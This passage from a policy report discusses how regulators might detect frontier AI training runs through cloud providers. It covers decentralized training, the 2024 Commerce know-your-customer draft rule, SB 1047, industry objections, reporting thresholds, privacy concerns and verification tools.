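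One organisation can coordinate a training run across several sites, or many people can contribute to a run without a central coordinator. Several AI companies already train across sites, and a regulator can ask the company about such a run. If a run has no coordinator, the regulator may have no one to ask and no single place to stop the training.

The main reply is that a frontier model still needs very many chips, wherever they are. Kryś and colleagues accept this and expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even across several locations. Transformer adds that anyone secretly linking many small sites would need large, visible fibre-optic construction. Covenant-72B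 weakens that point because it was trained without special cables, but nobody has shown that a frontier model could be.

Spreading a run across sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight hurt a DiLoCo model as much as dividing its training compute by 1.5. A rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

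How long the reply will remain valid is uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs by physical means. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier runs. It still thinks they are unlikely to catch up with frontier runs this decade, because their organisers will struggle to gather enough chips.

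These runs could reach a fixed compute threshold more easily than they could catch up with the frontier, which keeps advancing. A run would have to be about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would take less than two years at 20-fold annual growth. Epoch AI estimates that these runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, so it is uncertain whether they will reach that threshold.

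Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, because the chips exchange updates less often. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, the machines that generated attempts at tasks used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. A cloud provider that hosted only the generating machines would be right to classify their work as inference. It could learn that the work belonged to a training run only from the customer or from whoever hosted the machines that updated the model.

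Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could spread out their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring, and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting.

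## How each side of the policy debate uses the evidence

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report some of their customers' training runs. The draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), was meant to carry out two presidential orders. The first, from 2021, called for American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The second, from 2023, added a duty to report foreign customers who rented computing to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

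A provider's duty to report depended on what it knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, and it would infer that awareness if a provider deliberately ignored the facts. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, noted that each report would have to give the estimated FLOP, the run's expected dates, and details of the customer's training and cybersecurity practices.

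Later that year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed a different duty on cluster operators and covered American as well as foreign customers. When a customer used enough computing to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

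SB 1047 defined a cluster as having a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 100,000 H100s if the operator counts 16-bit operations, or 50,000 if it counts 8-bit operations. A customer could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with about 38,000 H100s, so a provider could have hosted such a run on a cluster too small for the bill to cover.

The Commerce Department had not finalised its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

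### The law in December 2026

The main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027), require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires cloud providers to look for training runs.

Three federal proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would create an AI regulator within the Commerce Department, but none has become law. As Transformer described them in December 2026, they would also place their main duties on developers. The MONITOR Act, for example, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would still need to learn about developers that never applied, possibly through reports from cloud providers.

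Restrictions on remote access to chips affect cloud providers more directly. In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations from renting advanced American chips, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), called it an interim rule. Such a restriction depends on who the customer is, so a provider could apply it even if it couldn't distinguish training from inference.

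Members of Congress have also proposed voluntary reporting. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would allow providers to report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, said that companies needed "legal clarity" before they could report.

### The case for a duty

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 that cloud providers should check their largest customers' identities, much as banks do. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended applying the checks only above a compute threshold, which the government could adjust, to avoid burdening ordinary customers.

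Heim and colleagues extended the argument in 2024, arguing that regulators mostly rely on what AI developers report about themselves, and that developers have growing reasons to hide things. A cloud provider has separate records, most of which it already keeps for billing. Governments already give companies similar roles. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and cloud companies have to report child sexual abuse material. A provider can also limit or withdraw a customer's access at any time, whereas a government has little control over a chip once it is sold.

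Some providers accept part of this argument. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), Microsoft supported requiring operators of powerful AI data centres to know their customers. A year later it asked Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the draft rule (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The two positions are compatible because the draft covered foreign customers of every size, and Microsoft wanted more targeted checks.

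### What providers say they can see

Commerce received 522 comments on its proposed rule, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Several trade associations wrote that providers see too little of their customers' work to file the reports the rule would require.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, made the strongest claim, saying that providers have no means to monitor workloads and "no way of knowing" when a customer trains a model. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) said that providers normally see how much computing a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added the period of use to that list. BSA said that providers lack the technical ability to tell what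 customers use large amounts of computing for.

CCIA (2024) and ten other associations made one of the stronger claims in a joint letter, which pointed out that providers don't readily have information on customers' training or cybersecurity practices. Heim and colleagues largely agree, since they think a provider would need access to code and data to verify details such as the type of training data.

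The claim that providers can't tell what customers use computing power for is weaker than it was in 2024. Researchers have since separated training from other work with 97% to 98% accuracy on small systems, though nobody has published a similar test on a large commercial cloud. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also noted that providers already analyse metadata to detect abuse of their services. Providers may therefore be unable to recognise training partly because they have had little reason to look for it.

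The draft covered any transaction that "could result" in the training of a large model, which a provider can often judge from an invoice without seeing what the customer runs. SIIA objected that almost any purchase of computing could meet this test, and asked Commerce to cover only use that "results in" training. That change would prevent many needless reports, but it would require providers to know what their customers did with the computing, which SIIA said they can't see.

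### Where to set the threshold

SIIA warned that if the rule stayed broad, irrelevant reports could overwhelm Commerce and distract it from the customers that mattered. Voci and BSA suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Voci would also count only computing done on advanced chips within a limited period, such as three months. Otherwise, providers would report customers who passed the threshold slowly through work other than training.

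A threshold this high would remove most of the false flags that Seferis and Fist's much lower one would produce. However, three months is slightly shorter than the 100 days that Seferis and Fist consider typical for a frontier run. A developer that spread 10^26 FLOP evenly over 100 days would use only 9×10^25 FLOP in any 90-day period, so even a provider that measured this accurately would not report the run.

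BSA also proposed that foreign customers notify the government themselves when they use this much computing. The provider would only check that they had done so, which it could do from its billing records. Large inference customers would send notices too, and somebody would still have to check whether any of them was secretly training a model.

### Privacy, cost and customers abroad

Heim and colleagues use the evidence on metadata to answer privacy objections. If a provider can estimate a job's type and size from ordinary records, it doesn't need to read the customer's code or data. They also propose limiting the checks to a few large companies, and they note that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals.

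This argument doesn't resolve an objection from the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, which argued that Commerce couldn't remove the Stored Communications Act's protections by regulation. That American privacy law covers customer records as well as the content that customers store, and the government normally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain them. BSA and SIIA raised the same objection, which would apply even if a provider could identify every training run perfectly.

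Congress could change the law, or providers could keep the records and release them only through legal process, which Heim and colleagues consider appropriate in many cases. Having customers send the notices themselves would also avoid the problem.

The Center for Democracy & Technology was also concerned that identity checks could endanger journalists and dissidents. To find out which customers were foreign, providers would probably ask everyone for documents such as passports, and many would keep copies. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* adds that large stores of customer data would attract hackers and government demands. These are serious objections to the 2024 draft, but a duty that applied only to customers with tens of thousands of AI chips would affect very few individuals.

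The two cost estimates also concern identity checks on a very wide range of customers, and neither includes the cost of classifying workloads. SIIA estimated that the checks could cost American providers $2.5 billion a year. It applied the share of revenue that US banks spend on such checks, 5.2%, to the cloud industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review, while Commerce had assumed $39. Even at $4,500 each, reviewing 100 large AI customers would cost a provider $450,000.

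A narrower rule would not necessarily stop customers from moving abroad. Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, reports that Amazon Web Services told the Commerce Department the draft rule could drive customers to foreign providers or to their own, less secure hardware. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) named Huawei and Alibaba as likely beneficiaries. The regulator would also lose access to the records of any customer that left.

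A customer who needs 38,000 advanced chips has fewer alternative providers than one who needs a web server, but supporters of a duty still take seriously the risk that customers will move abroad. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it too. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University, recommended that the Commerce Department go ahead with identity checks but wait to require reports on AI training until allies had agreed to similar rules.

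### What happens after a flag

How accurate a provider has to be depends on what it does after flagging a workload. Asking the customer about it takes a little of their time, but reporting it to the government can reveal confidential plans, and refusing service can stop a company's work.

Suppose that acting on a correct flag prevents a harm of size B, while acting on a wrong one causes a harm of size C. If p is the share of flags that are correct, acting does more good than harm when

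p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 large customers, in which the provider flags all 10 that are training a model. The sizes of the harms are illustrative.

| Response to a flag | Harm of a wrong flag (C), compared with B | Share of flags that must be correct | Wrong flags allowed | False positive rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the customer | One hundredth | 1% | 990 | 100% |
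| Report to the government | Half | 33% | 20 | 2% |
| Refusal of service | Ten times | 91% | 1 | 0.1% |

With these values, the provider could reasonably question every large customer. Rahman and Tajdari measured a false positive rate of about 3%, which would be somewhat too high for automatic reports and about 30 times too high for automatic refusals. If the provider questioned customers first and 10 of the 13 remaining flags were correct, that would justify a report but not a refusal.

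The 2024 draft treated reports and refusals separately. Commerce could have ordered providers to restrict foreign customers' accounts, but only after investigating and finding a link to malicious cyber activity. BSA pointed out that violations could lead to civil penalties of $250,000 or more and prison sentences of up to 20 years. A provider facing such penalties would probably report doubtful cases rather than risk missing a real one.

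### When the provider is also the developer

The case for using providers as a separate source of information is weakest for the leading developers. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. OpenAI partners with Microsoft, and Anthropic partners with Amazon and Google. A provider that reported a partner's training run could delay a product it expects to profit from, or damage its relationship with one of its largest customers.

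Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use as well, so that a company couldn't avoid them by saying it has no customer. The regulator would then receive records of the company's computing, but the company would be reporting on itself, which is the weakness in current regulation that they wanted independent providers to correct. The 2024 draft would have done even less about this weakness, because it covered foreign customers and not American developers.

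A regulator could send inspectors to compare a company's reports with its power and network readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) examines stronger methods for governments to check one another's use of thousands of AI chips. These include security features built into the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A secure chip could provide evidence about the computations it runs, so an inspector would depend less on the data centre's owner and on guesses from power draw.

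Trade associations cite the limits of metadata as a reason not to make providers report training, while supporters of strict verification cite them as a reason to develop better tools. Heim co-wrote both the 2024 paper on cloud providers and the 2025 paper on verification. He can consistently support both approaches because a provider needs much less evidence to question a customer than a government needs to trust a rival.

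Many of the stronger tools do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments would need safeguards against abusing them. These tools could also revive the privacy objection that the use of metadata was meant to address. A chip that records its own computations could reveal more about a customer's work than an invoice or a power meter does, unless its designers ensure that it discloses only what an inspector needs.
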